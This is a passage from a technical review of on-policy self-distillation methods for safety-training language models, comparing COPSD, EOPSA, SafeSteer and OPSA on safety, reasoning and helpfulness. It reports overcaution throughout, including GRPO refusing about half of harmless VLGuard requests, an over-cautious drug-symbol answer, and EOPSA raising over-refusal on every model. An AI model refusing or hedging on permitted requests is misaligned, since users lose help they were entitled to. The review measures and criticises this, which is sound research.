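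2. For safety requests, three larger models (Qwen3-VL-235B, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1) answer under the constitution, and a judge model picks answers that are both safer and more useful. The base model rewrites these in its own style. The researchers then sample from the rewrites so that their lengths match those of the base model's original answers.
3. The teacher trains on 5,000 of these examples for two passes.
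4. The student writes 16 answers to each request, without the constitution. The teacher, with the constitution, scores every token in them.

The score for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, as in the less compute-intensive version of self-distillation. COPSD then adds the scores of later tokens, so a harmful paragraph can lower the total for a harmless opening that came before it. It converts these totals into advantages as GRPO does with rewards, but separately at each position. A hybrid version also uses a reward model that grades whole answers. In good answers, this version increases the reward for tokens that the teacher favours, and in bad answers it reduces their penalty. COPSD leaves the constitution out of general requests during distillation.

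Fine-tuning the teacher took 3 hours on eight A100 processors, and the second stage took about 26 hours on sixteen. COPSD is no longer strictly self-distillation, because many of the teacher's safe answers originally came from much larger models.

The table compares the standard version with GRPO, using a reward for both safety and helpfulness, on three models. "Plain OPSD" is the pilot version with the constitution. SIUO and MSS-Bench test whether a model notices that the situation in an image makes an ordinary request unsafe. Higher is better in every column.

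| Model and method | BeaverTails-V safety | BeaverTails-V helpfulness | SIUO safety | MSS-Bench safety | VLGuard safety | VLGuard compliance | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-VL-4B** | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.9 | 77.3 | 70.4 | 95.0 | 74.8 |
| Plain OPSD | 64.5 | 25.0 | 77.8 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 96.6 | 71.1 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 50.7 | 85.0 | 89.8 | 95.1 | 51.8 | 57.3 |
| COPSD | 77.8 | 81.3 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 81.1 | 94.8 | 72.7 |
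| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.1 | 59.8 | 67.6 | 97.3 | 65.6 |
| GRPO | 84.0 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 78.7 | 87.9 | 55.4 | 60.3 |
| COPSD | 90.5 | 93.3 | 79.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 94.6 | 66.0 |
| **InternVL-3.5-8B** | 50.0 | 50.0 | 35.3 | 56.3 | 78.8 | 97.5 | 75.2 |
| GRPO | 78.1 | 82.8 | 32.9 | 59.3 | 76.6 | 97.1 | 70.2 |
| COPSD | 84.2 | 82.5 | 44.9 | 63.0 | 83.3 | 96.6 | 72.5 |

COPSD reverses the loss of helpfulness and preserves most of the model's mathematical ability, but it is not always the safest method. GRPO was safer on VLGuard with both Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and on SIUO and MSS-Bench with Qwen3-VL-4B. GRPO was also about a point safer on VLSBench with both models, though all three methods scored close to 100 there.

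GRPO's strong VLGuard scores came with over-refusal, as it complied with only about half of the harmless requests. Over-refusal less easily explains its lead on SIUO and MSS-Bench, where usefulness ratings hardly changed. Plain OPSD also beat COPSD on MSS-Bench and VLGuard, so recalibrating the teacher produced fuller answers but reduced safety somewhat.

Part of the improvement comes from the fine-tuning data, not distillation. Ordinary SFT, without the constitution in the prompts, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 74.5 for safety and 83.9 for helpfulness on BeaverTails-V. On InternVL, on-policy distillation from that SFT model reached 79.3 and 84.0, close to COPSD's results.

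When Wen and colleagues left the base model's own answers out of the teacher's training mix, the student was about as safe, but its MathVista score fell from 72.7 to 64.6. This fits the earlier conjecture that safety data reduce capability less when they resemble the model's own writing. Training the teacher for five passes instead of two lowered the student's safety win rate on BeaverTails-V from 77.8 to 55.7.

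The helpfulness win rates are somewhat suspect, because they come from model judges and one of the showcased answers is poor. A user asked whether an object in a picture could promote drug use. The original model correctly identified an anarchy symbol and answered no. The COPSD student called the object a sticker or label, did not determine whether it was a drug, and recommended poison control and emergency services. Wen and colleagues present this as the better answer. It is longer than a refusal but still over-cautious, and a check on length alone would not detect the over-caution.

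### Reasoning without doubt

When a reasoning model's answers shrink, it can also lose words such as "wait" or "maybe", which it often writes in the middle of a solution before finding a mistake. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted how often ten such words appeared in answers to 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model usually got wrong. They varied how much of the solution the model had in its prompt.

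| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning passage | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that already has the solution has little uncertainty to resolve, so its answers are correct and brief. However, they make poor training data for a student that must find the solution alone. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without the solution, its AIME24 accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0%. When they instead used 800 correct answers written with the solution in view, accuracy fell to 20.2%.

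On-policy training did not remove the problem. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, self-distillation lowered AIME24 accuracy by about 40% of its starting value on the DeepSeek model, 46% on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 12% on the 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy fell less when the solution omitted its reasoning passage. A lower learning rate only delayed the decline, and a prompt asking the teacher to express more uncertainty helped slightly. Moving the teacher 5% of the way toward the student at each step made the results worse, as it did in the multilingual safety experiments.

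One competition problem was to count the ways of filling a grid with digits under two conditions. The student trained by self-distillation worked out a pattern, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000 without applying one of the conditions. The student trained with GRPO checked its work several times and found the correct answer, 45.

To test whether the missing words caused the drop in accuracy or were a by-product, Kim and colleagues trained with GRPO and penalised the ten words, even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is evidence that suppressing doubt lowers accuracy. The evidence would be stronger with a control that penalised other, equally common words, because any penalty on frequent words could disturb a model's reasoning.

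Earlier work from the same group supports this. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuning models on their own correct reasoning with the doubt suppressed lowered AIME24 accuracy from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another. The drops amount to only two and four problems, respectively.

Shorter reasoning is not always worse. In chemistry, self-distillation improved accuracy while shortening the answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrow task, which had only six main types of problem in both training and testing. Mathematics tests contain unfamiliar problems, where reconsidering its reasoning helps a model more.

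### Thinking models that get worse

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that accuracy fell in all five reasoning models they trained with full solutions in the teacher's prompt. Averaged over three mathematics competitions, it fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 63.5% to 57.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The smallest drop was from 61.2% to 60.4%, for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

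The controls separate the effect of the teacher's context from the effect of on-policy training. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when the 8-billion-parameter model taught it without seeing the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher saw the solution. Both runs limited training answers to 4,096 tokens, so the limit alone cannot explain the drop. Giving the teacher only the final answer also did less harm than giving it the full solution.

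With answers limited to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, they did no better and often did worse.

Kaur and colleagues looked for a cause at "forks", positions where even the teacher's most likely token has a probability below 25%. With the full solution, the median share of forks fell from 8.3% to 3.5% on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, but stayed near 6% on a comparable model that does not reason at length. In one rollout that reached the right answer, the teacher gave a "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did (a log-probability difference of 12.7).

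The trained students wrote slightly fewer words of doubt. Words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and words for backtracking fell from 6.45 to 6.29. This drop seems too small to explain a loss of several points, and Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, whose self-distillation matched GRPO in mathematics, but the set-ups differed. According to Kim and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues switched thinking mode off for the student and on for the teacher, so the student learned from a more deliberate teacher. When Kim and colleagues repeated this set-up on a small Qwen3 model, accuracy rose at first and later fell. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports the best accuracy with thinking off only for the student, and a sharp decline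 with thinking on for both.

Turning thinking off for both the student and the teacher during training may avoid most of the loss in accuracy. When Kaur and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its average accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 59.1% before training and 53.2% after training with thinking on.

### Do the results from mathematics apply to safety?

On present evidence, the findings from mathematics apply only in part to safety training. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Kaur and colleagues trained a model for safety, and the main model in the constitution study does not reason at length. The closest test is Lee and colleagues' self-distillation run, in which the smallest Qwen3 model kept its average reasoning accuracy. A loss on long, hard problems might not show in an average, but there was no sign of a collapse like the one in mathematics.

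The difference makes sense because a safety context contains no solutions. On a harmless mathematics question, the teacher has no more information about the answer than the student, so the teacher's probability for "wait" should hardly change. Any damage to the student's mathematical ability would have to be indirect, through the parameters it uses for every kind of request.

The risk is greater when the model reasons about safety, because the teacher's context often contains the verdict. In *EOPSA*, the teacher's prompt for a harmful request tells it to identify the intent and the risks, "concluding that it must be refused". The prompt for a harmless request describes the request as safe, as in OPSA. Either prompt probably makes the teacher less likely to produce a thought such as "maybe the user means something else". The student never receives the verdict and may need that thought on a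 borderline request. No experiment described here tests this. A constitution or policy that leaves the verdict to the teacher should reduce this risk, although the pilot study shows that it can still make the teacher terse.

Some brevity is deliberate, because OPSA's context calls for brief refusals. Short refusals after OPSA training therefore mean that the training has worked. EOPSA's context allows constructive guidance when it is safe. In both cases, the worrying sign is a change in the answers to harmless requests.

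### Signs to monitor during a run

Developers can track several measures by sampling answers to a fixed set of requests from the starting model and each checkpoint. Each measure has missed, or nearly missed, at least one failure.

| Sign | How to measure it | A failure it revealed | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Mean and median number of tokens | Plain OPSD under a constitution | With short limits, damaged thinking models looked as good as before |
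| Entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token | Fell from 0.378 to 0.248 on the DeepSeek model in mathematics | Stayed at 0.10 on Qwen3-8B with thinking off, while AIME24 accuracy slipped from 25% to 23% |
| Diversity | One minus Self-BLEU, the overlap in wording among answers to the same question | Plain OPSD under a constitution | Ignores whether the varied answers are any good |
| Thinking density | Words of doubt per 1,000 tokens | Fell with accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B | Backtracking words fell by only 2% in models that lost several points |
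| Refusals of harmless requests | Share refused | GRPO's 51.8% compliance on VLGuard | Compliance stayed at 96.6% under plain OPSD while helpfulness halved |

Entropy at one position is −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens, and it is zero when the model is certain. Entropy and length can change separately. In the runs by Wen and colleagues, GRPO mainly reduced entropy, while plain OPSD mainly reduced length, so a developer who tracked only one of these measures would have missed one of the failures. Thinking density, a measure from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, corrects for length, unlike a simple count of "wait" and "maybe".

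Answer length is most useful when the developer reports it separately for harmful and harmless requests. Answers to harmful requests may become shorter only because the student is learning to refuse. For reasoning models, the test should allow answers as long as those in actual use, even if the training rollouts are much shorter.

Developers can also run a quick check before training starts by sampling answers from the teacher with its context while they measure the flip rate. If the teacher's answers to harmless requests are already shorter or more hedged than the starting model's, the student will probably learn to write that way. But a teacher that passes this check can still produce a poor student. The COPSD teacher that trained for five passes still wrote long answers with high entropy, and its student lost most of its variety and much of its safety. Wen and colleagues conclude that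 length and entropy are not goals in themselves, and they choose between teachers by how safe, helpful and capable the resulting students are.

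## Choosing which tokens to train on

A teacher with a high flip rate may still correct the student poorly once the student has begun an unsafe answer. *EOPSA* identifies two problems with training on every token of the student's answers. The teacher's corrections become unreliable late in an unsafe answer, and many of the largest gaps between teacher and student concern wording rather than safety. EOPSA therefore keeps rollouts short at first and computes the loss on about 2% of their tokens.

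### The teacher rescue rate

To measure the first fault, the EOPSA researchers let the student write the first t tokens of an answer to a harmful request. The teacher, with its instruction to refuse, then wrote the rest, and a safety classifier judged the combined text. The teacher rescue rate (TRR) is the probability of a safe result:

$$\text{TRR}_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_h}\;\mathbb{E}_{y^S_{1:t} \sim P_S}\;\mathbb{E}_{y^T_{>t} \sim P_T}\big[\,J(x,\; y^S_{1:t} \oplus y^T_{>t})\,\big]$$

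Here x is a request from the harmful set, y^S_{1:t} is the student's prefix, y^T_{>t} is the teacher's continuation, and ⊕ joins the two. J is 1 if the classifier labels the whole answer safe and 0 otherwise. With an empty prefix, the rate is the share of harmful requests that the teacher answers safely on its own.

The rate drops steeply as the untrained student's prefix grows, much as teachers lose accuracy on long mathematics answers, with the decline sometimes beginning within a few hundred tokens. In *Less is More* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher finished solutions that a smaller student had begun. The teacher solved 65.3% of the MATH-500 problems from the beginning, 62.7% after 100 tokens of the student's text and 51.8% after 300. The student alone solved 51.0%.

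In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), when the student's answer was wrong, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the prefix got longer. That method trains on the whole answer when the student succeeds and only on a prefix when it fails. EOPSA applies the same limit to all answers, which its researchers list as a limitation.

A low rescue rate does not prove that late corrections do harm. A teacher that fails to rescue an answer may still give a refusal a higher probability than the student does, and the student could learn from that difference. The rate is also an average over all harmful requests, so it includes prefixes where the student was already refusing and needed no rescue.

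### A rollout limit that lengthens

EOPSA also reversed the roles, so that the teacher wrote a safe opening and the student finished it. The student's ending was safe more often when the opening was longer. The paper concludes that training should use the longest rollouts that the teacher can still correct. *O²PD* (2026) similarly reports that students do better in mathematics after more of the teacher's text. But these results only loosely support EOPSA's conclusion, because in training the student continues its own openings, not the teacher's.

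EOPSA sets the limit like this:

1. Before training and after every 50 steps, the student writes prefixes of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens for a held-out set of harmful requests.
2. The teacher finishes each answer, and the classifier judges it.
3. The limit becomes the longest of the three lengths with a rescue rate of at least 0.75. If none qualifies, the limit is 128.
4. Until the next check, the student stops writing when it reaches the limit.

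On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the limit started at 128 and jumped to 1,024 at step 50 of 200. The teacher's parameters never changed, so the rescue rate rose only because the student's prefixes had become safer. By step 200, the rescue rate was higher than the teacher's safety rate without any prefix.

The student therefore generates long rollouts only after it has mostly stopped writing harmful ones. It gets little practice at abandoning a harmful answer several hundred tokens in, although learning to recover from its own bad text is one reason to train on-policy. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) warns that training only on prefixes may neglect behaviour that appears late in an answer, including safety refusals. It recommends lengthening the prefix during training, as EOPSA does, and testing safety separately before release.

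### Large gaps on ordinary words

For the second fault, the researchers measured the KL divergence at each position of the student's answers. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence. The researchers then sorted these high-KL positions into six classes by comparing the student's most likely next token with the teacher's.

| Class | Difference between the two tokens | Example (student → teacher) | Kept for training |
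|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | Only the teacher turns away from the task | First → But | Yes |
| Intent | The student carries out the task, the teacher examines it | make → check | Yes |
| Risk | At least one word concerns harm or refusal | user → safety | Yes |
| Function | Both are grammatical words or punctuation | on → or | No |
| Consistent | The tokens are the same, with different probabilities | want → want | No |
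| Other | Any remaining difference | approach → handle | No |

The last three classes made up 71.0% of the high-KL tokens and 51.7% of those tokens' total KL. *EOPSA* attributes these differences mainly to style, because an instruction in the teacher's prompt changes the teacher's general wording as well as how it responds to the request. Training on these tokens could alter the student's ordinary writing and reasoning without improving safety.

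It is uncertain how much of the KL comes from style rather than safety. If safety tokens account for 48.3% of the KL in a subset that holds 80% of the total, they account for at least about 39% of all KL. Yet the tokens that the filter kept during training accounted for only 7.3%. The researchers take the lower figure as confirmation that style dominates. It could also mean that training closes the safety gaps first, leaving the differences in style, or that the filter misses some tokens that matter.

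### How the filter recognises a token

The filter uses word lists that another language model builds before training. The untrained student answers a separate set of harmful requests, and the software takes the 16 positions with the highest KL in each answer. A model such as GPT-4o then classifies the pairs of tokens using written definitions and later checks the finished lists. During training, the software only looks up the two most likely tokens at each position, which takes almost no time.

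Each model family needs its own lists. The pivot list for Qwen includes "but", "however", "wait" and "maybe". It also includes "which", a doubtful sign of a refusal. Three people who classified 600 held-out pairs agreed with the filter's keep-or-drop decision 95.1% of the time. They used the same definitions as the filter, so their agreement shows that the lists implement those definitions well, but not that the definitions select the tokens that make a model safe.

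With the limit L and the filter, the loss for one answer is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{\min(|y|,\,L)} m_t\, D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, c is the teacher's instruction, m_t is 1 for a kept position and 0 for any other, and N is the number of kept positions, or 1 if there are none. At a kept position, the loss still compares probabilities for many possible tokens (the 512 most likely, in practice), not just the two that the filter looked up.

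A loss on seven tokens can move the parameters about as far as a loss on seven hundred. This is because the formula averages over the kept positions, and the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients by their recent size.

### A short answer, step by step

Suppose someone asks for a phishing email, and the possible limits are 4, 8 and 16 tokens instead of 128, 256 and 1,024. On ten held-out requests, the teacher rescues nine answers after 4 tokens, eight after 8 and five after 16. The rescue rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the limit is 8.

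The student writes "User wants an email. First create a fake" and has to stop, before it can add "bank notice" and the rest. Ignoring the full stop, the teacher's and student's preferences might look like this, with invented KL values:

| Position | Student's most likely token | Teacher's most likely token | KL | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Okay | 1.3 | Other |
| 2 | wants | wants | 0.3 | Consistent |
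| 3 | an | a | 0.2 | Function |
| 4 | email | message | 0.6 | Other |
| 5 | First | But | 1.2 | Pivot |
| 6 | create | check | 0.9 | Intent |
| 7 | a | a | 0.1 | Consistent |
| 8 | fake | safe | 1.4 | Risk |

Plain self-distillation would train on all eight positions, with a total KL of 6.0. EOPSA keeps positions 5, 6 and 8, whose KL averages 1.17. A simpler filter that kept the three positions with the largest KL would choose 8, 1 and 5, so it would train the student to open with "Okay" but not to change "create" to "check".

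### What each remedy contributed

The researchers tested the two remedies separately on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The safety score is the share of harmful requests to which the model gave no harmful answer, averaged over four benchmarks. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and code. The runs without the adaptive limit still had a maximum length of 4,096 tokens.

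| Training | Safety | Over-refusal | Reasoning | Tokens in the loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4 | 0.2 | 62.8 | – |
| Neither remedy | 83.5 | 6.8 | 60.5 | 654 |
| Rollout limit only | 86.1 | 6.8 | 60.5 | 473 |
| Filter only | 89.2 | 7.4 | 61.2 | 8.8 |
| Both | 91.2 | 6.2 | 61.7 | 7.4 |

Plain self-distillation provides about four fifths of the total improvement in safety. The filter improves safety more than the other remedy, and is the only one of the two associated with better reasoning. The gain in reasoning is small and varies across tests. With both remedies, the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, returned to its starting level of about 33%, but accuracy on GPQA remained about four points below its own.

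Other results from *EOPSA* suggest that chance could account for differences of several points. The researchers also varied the threshold for the rescue rate, with the filter on:

- A threshold of 1.0 requires the teacher to rescue every held-out answer, so the limit should almost never rise above 128. That run scored 87.5 for safety, whereas a run with a fixed limit of 128 and essentially the same filter scored 90.0.
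- A threshold of 0.25 should allow long rollouts early on, much like having no adaptive limit. It scored 83.8, compared with 89.2 for the filter-only run in the table.

Each pair should give similar results, but the gaps within pairs are at least as large as the 2 to 3 points that the limit adds. The researchers also used the best checkpoint of each run for the final evaluation, which tends to inflate scores, and chose the threshold of 0.75 because it performed best.

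Among fixed limits tested without the filter, a moderate length worked best. Safety was 80.3 with 32 tokens, 84.2 with 128, 85.1 with 512 and 82.8 with 1,024. The adaptive limit scored only one point more than the best fixed one, so a developer could probably use 512 tokens without measuring the rescue rate. Even 32 tokens produced most of the improvement, perhaps because training on early tokens also affects later ones. In mathematics, Zhou and colleagues found that training on the first 100 tokens reduced the KL at later, untrained positions by 30% to 40%.

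Updating the teacher made a larger difference than either remedy. When the researchers copied the student's parameters into the teacher every 100 steps, with no limit or filter, the safety score rose from 83.5 to 91.6, about the same as EOPSA's, but the average reasoning score fell from 60.5 to 55.4.

### Scores and savings on five models

The researchers trained five models in all. R1-7B is DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the others belong to the Qwen3 family.

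| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after | Tokens in the loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4 | 91.2 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4 | 98.1 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| R1-7B | 45.2 | 96.1 | 1.4 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.6 | 99.2 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.0 | 99.7 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 11.8 |

Average reasoning accuracy fell by about one point on the smallest model and changed by at most slightly more than half a point on the others. The larger models became much safer with almost no measured loss in reasoning accuracy.

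EOPSA raised over-refusal on every model, most of all on R1-7B. It made that model much safer and much more cautious than plain self-distillation, which had left it with a safety score of 75.6 and an over-refusal rate of 5.4%. The over-refusal rate counts answers with needless warnings as well as outright refusals.

The filter's rules may contribute to this. The filter counts a position as a pivot only if the teacher turns away from the task and the student does not. If the student begins to turn away from a harmless request with "But" where the teacher would continue with "The", the filter classes the position as "Other" and drops it, so the student misses a correction towards helpfulness. The intent class is one-sided in the same way, and only the risk class works in both directions. Like OPSA, EOPSA includes an instruction to help with harmless requests, but the filter removes part of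 its effect.

On both smaller Qwen3 models, the student became safer than its fixed teacher. One-sided corrections could also explain this, because a student that learns only from the positions where the teacher is more cautious can end up more cautious than the teacher.

Compared with plain self-distillation on the same number of requests, EOPSA reduced the time for generating rollouts by 49% and the time for training by 28%. Training time fell far less than the number of tokens used for training, which fell by 99%, because both models still have to process the whole rollout before the filter drops any tokens. Compared with OPSA, EOPSA reduced rollout time by 94% and training time by 97%, mostly because it used less data. Its 200 steps use 6,400 rollouts, about a twentieth of OPSA's number.

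Shorter rollouts save more time when full answers are long. Zhou and colleagues cut the time per step from 194 seconds to 8 by stopping at 100 tokens instead of about 1,000. When they trained add-on matrices, short rollouts gave higher math accuracy than full ones on all nine pairs of models. With full-parameter training, full rollouts were slightly better on one of two pairs. On the smallest pair from a single model generation, which most resembles self-distillation, short rollouts left the student's accuracy unchanged, while full ones lowered it.

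### SafeSteer

Whereas EOPSA picks positions in the answer, *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) limits the loss by comparing the probabilities of only 50 tokens from the vocabulary at every position. It also replaces the teacher's instruction with a direct change to the teacher's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the model.

They build on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. To find the direction d, they compare the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. The teacher is a copy of the model that adds d to the activations entering one layer, at every token:

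$$h^\star = h + d$$

This teacher refuses almost everything, including between 96.5% and 100% of the harmless requests in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Li, An and colleagues use its over-refusal to find the safety tokens:

1. The teacher writes eight answers to each of the 160 harmless instructions, and the software keeps the first five or seven tokens, depending on the model family. Nearly all are refusals.
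2. At each position, the software calculates log(p_T(v)/p_0(v)) for every token v, where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_0 the original model's.
3. The 200 tokens with the highest values at that position get one vote each.
4. The 50 tokens with the most votes become the safety set S.

The student then answers 100 harmful requests, eight times each, and trains with a reverse KL that covers only the safety set:

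$$\sum_{v \in S} p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Each term in this sum is lowest when the student's probability is the teacher's divided by e, or about 37% of it, whereas reverse KL over the whole vocabulary is lowest when the student matches the teacher. The tokens outside the set take up the remaining probability. If the teacher gives "cannot" a probability of 0.90, the partial loss pulls the student's probability towards 0.33. This makes it gentler than full distillation, which may help to explain why the student does not become as cautious as its teacher.

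The table shows the average attack success rate on seven safety benchmarks and the average score on five general capability tests, when the model always picks the most likely token.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.61 | 62.86 |
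| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.64 | 63.18 |

These models were already fairly safe, so the method had little to correct. It corrected little of even that on the two Llama models, perhaps because their learning rate was ten times lower than Qwen's. With sampling at temperature 1, Llama-3.2-3B also lost 4.5 points of capability, and its mathematics score fell from 35.4% to 23.8%. All four students still refused fewer than 4% of AlpacaEval requests, but these are mostly ordinary requests, so the benchmark barely tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

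Li, An and colleagues compared two ways of setting up the teacher, steering it and giving it a system prompt. Attack success rates across the four teachers ranged from 0.69% to 4.46% with the prompt and from 0% to 0.07% with steering. But the prompt was only two general sentences about never producing harmful content, much weaker than OPSA's strict context. The experiment also compared only the teachers, not students trained by them, so it does not show that steering produces a better student.

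Training with reverse KL over the whole vocabulary gave a lower average of the mathematics and programming scores than the version restricted to 50 tokens. The difference was 0.4 and 0.9 points on the two Qwen models and 3.9 and 2.3 on the two Llama models. The paper reports only capability for this comparison, so the restricted version may have kept more capability because it learned less from the teacher.

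Another variant shows such a trade-off between safety and capability. It rescales the probabilities within the safety set to sum to one, which makes the loss a proper KL divergence. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced attack success from 1.48% to 0.21% and capability from 69.2 to 66.1. The rescaled loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the 50 tokens, so it does not control their total probability.

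### Does KL find the safety tokens by itself?

Fu and colleagues expect the KL loss to concentrate training, without any filter, on the tokens that decide whether the model refuses. EOPSA offers a more direct test of this than their analysis of early tokens did. In the following runs on Qwen3-1.7B, all rollouts stopped at 128 tokens:

| Tokens in the loss | Safety |
|---|---|
| All | 84.2 |
| A random 2% | 80.4 |
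| The 2% with the highest KL | 85.3 |
| About 2%, chosen by the word lists | 90.0 |

KL is a useful guide, since training on the highest-KL tokens worked better than training on random ones and slightly better than training on all tokens. Choosing tokens with the word lists worked better still, so a high KL does not reliably show that a token matters for safety. The claim by Fu and colleagues is therefore about half right, because KL concentrates the training on a few tokens but many of them are the wrong ones.

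KL plays a similar, partial role in research on mathematics. *TIP* (2026) finds that tokens are useful where the student is uncertain, and where it is confident but the teacher strongly disagrees. Choosing half the tokens by the student's uncertainty alone worked as well as using all of them, or better. KL was most useful for finding the confident mistakes that selection by uncertainty missed.

It is also unclear whether the "wrong" tokens are as irrelevant as *EOPSA* implies. The researchers trained the same model on each class alone:

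| Class | Safety | Tokens in the loss per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 89.3 | 0.45 |
| Risk | 83.9 | 1.14 |
| Consistent | 79.3 | 115.17 |
| Other | 79.1 | 7.13 |
| Pivot | 78.0 | 0.33 |
| Function | 75.6 | 1.79 |

The starting model scored 54.4, so training on even punctuation and grammatical words produced more than half of EOPSA's improvement. Two of the supposedly neutral classes did slightly better than pivots. One reason may be that the classes depend only on the most likely token. If the student gives "to" a probability of 0.99, and the teacher gives "to" 0.5 and "but" 0.4, the position counts as consistent, although the teacher gives "but" almost as much probability as "to". Training at that position therefore also raises the student's probability of "but".

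The choice of tokens can still matter a lot. When Li, An and colleagues chose SafeSteer's 50 tokens using text from the unsteered Llama-3-8B, they got mostly paragraph breaks and other formatting. Training on these raised attack success on one benchmark from 1% to 75%, as the model learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing. Full-vocabulary KL partly protects against this because it also compares the probabilities of the words that could follow.

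The share of KL due to style should also depend on the teacher's instruction. The 71% figure comes from a teacher instructed to reason about intent and risks, and OPSA's instruction to refuse briefly may produce a different share.

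## Measured results against off-policy fine-tuning

The main published evidence that on-policy self-distillation beats off-policy fine-tuning for safety comes from Fu and colleagues, who compared OPSA with ThinkSafe and SafeChain on five models. A rival group later reran OPSA and ThinkSafe on three models and confirmed only part of the result.

### OPSA on five models

Fu and colleagues took all the training requests from SafeChain and updated every parameter of each model. They used the same learning rate and number of passes for each method. The table gives averages over the five models. The composite safety score again combines harmful answers and over-refusal.

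| Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Composite safety score | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 89.7 | 67.9 |

OPSA scores higher than ThinkSafe on both safety and reasoning for every model, by an average of 4.00 points in safety and 3.04 in reasoning. The safety lead ranges from 8.9 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 0.3 on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On that Qwen3 model, OPSA gave harmful answers slightly more often than ThinkSafe (1.9% against 1.1%) and scored higher on safety only because it refused fewer harmless requests.

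Fu and colleagues also varied the training data on the two smallest models, where OPSA had its largest leads. OPSA had the higher safety score at every size tested, from 10% to 100% of the SafeChain requests, by an average of 6.6 points on the Qwen3 model and 7.6 on the DeepSeek model. They then tried 24 small mixtures, with 8 to 128 harmful requests and up to ten harmless requests for each harmful one. OPSA scored higher on safety with all 24 mixtures on the Qwen3 model and with 22 on the DeepSeek model. Such consistent results make chance an unlikely explanation for the safety lead on small models. They reported no reasoning scores for these runs.

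### Which tests produced the reasoning gain

The reasoning average combines five tests: HumanEval and MBPP for programming, GSM8K and MATH500 for mathematics, and GPQA for science. The first two columns of the table show the average change from the untrained models, in points.

| Test | ThinkSafe | OPSA | OPSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −5.2 | +3.4 | +8.66 |
| GPQA | −4.6 | −0.2 | +4.46 |
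| MATH500 | −5.2 | −3.7 | +1.51 |
| GSM8K | −3.3 | −2.4 | +0.89 |
| MBPP | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.37 |
| Average | −3.5 | −0.4 | +3.04 |

HumanEval accounts for more than half of OPSA's lead, and without it the average lead would be 1.6 points. OPSA still lowers accuracy in mathematics, though slightly less than ThinkSafe does. Most of OPSA's loss comes from the smallest Qwen3 model, whose MATH500 score fell from 75.7% to 64.1%.

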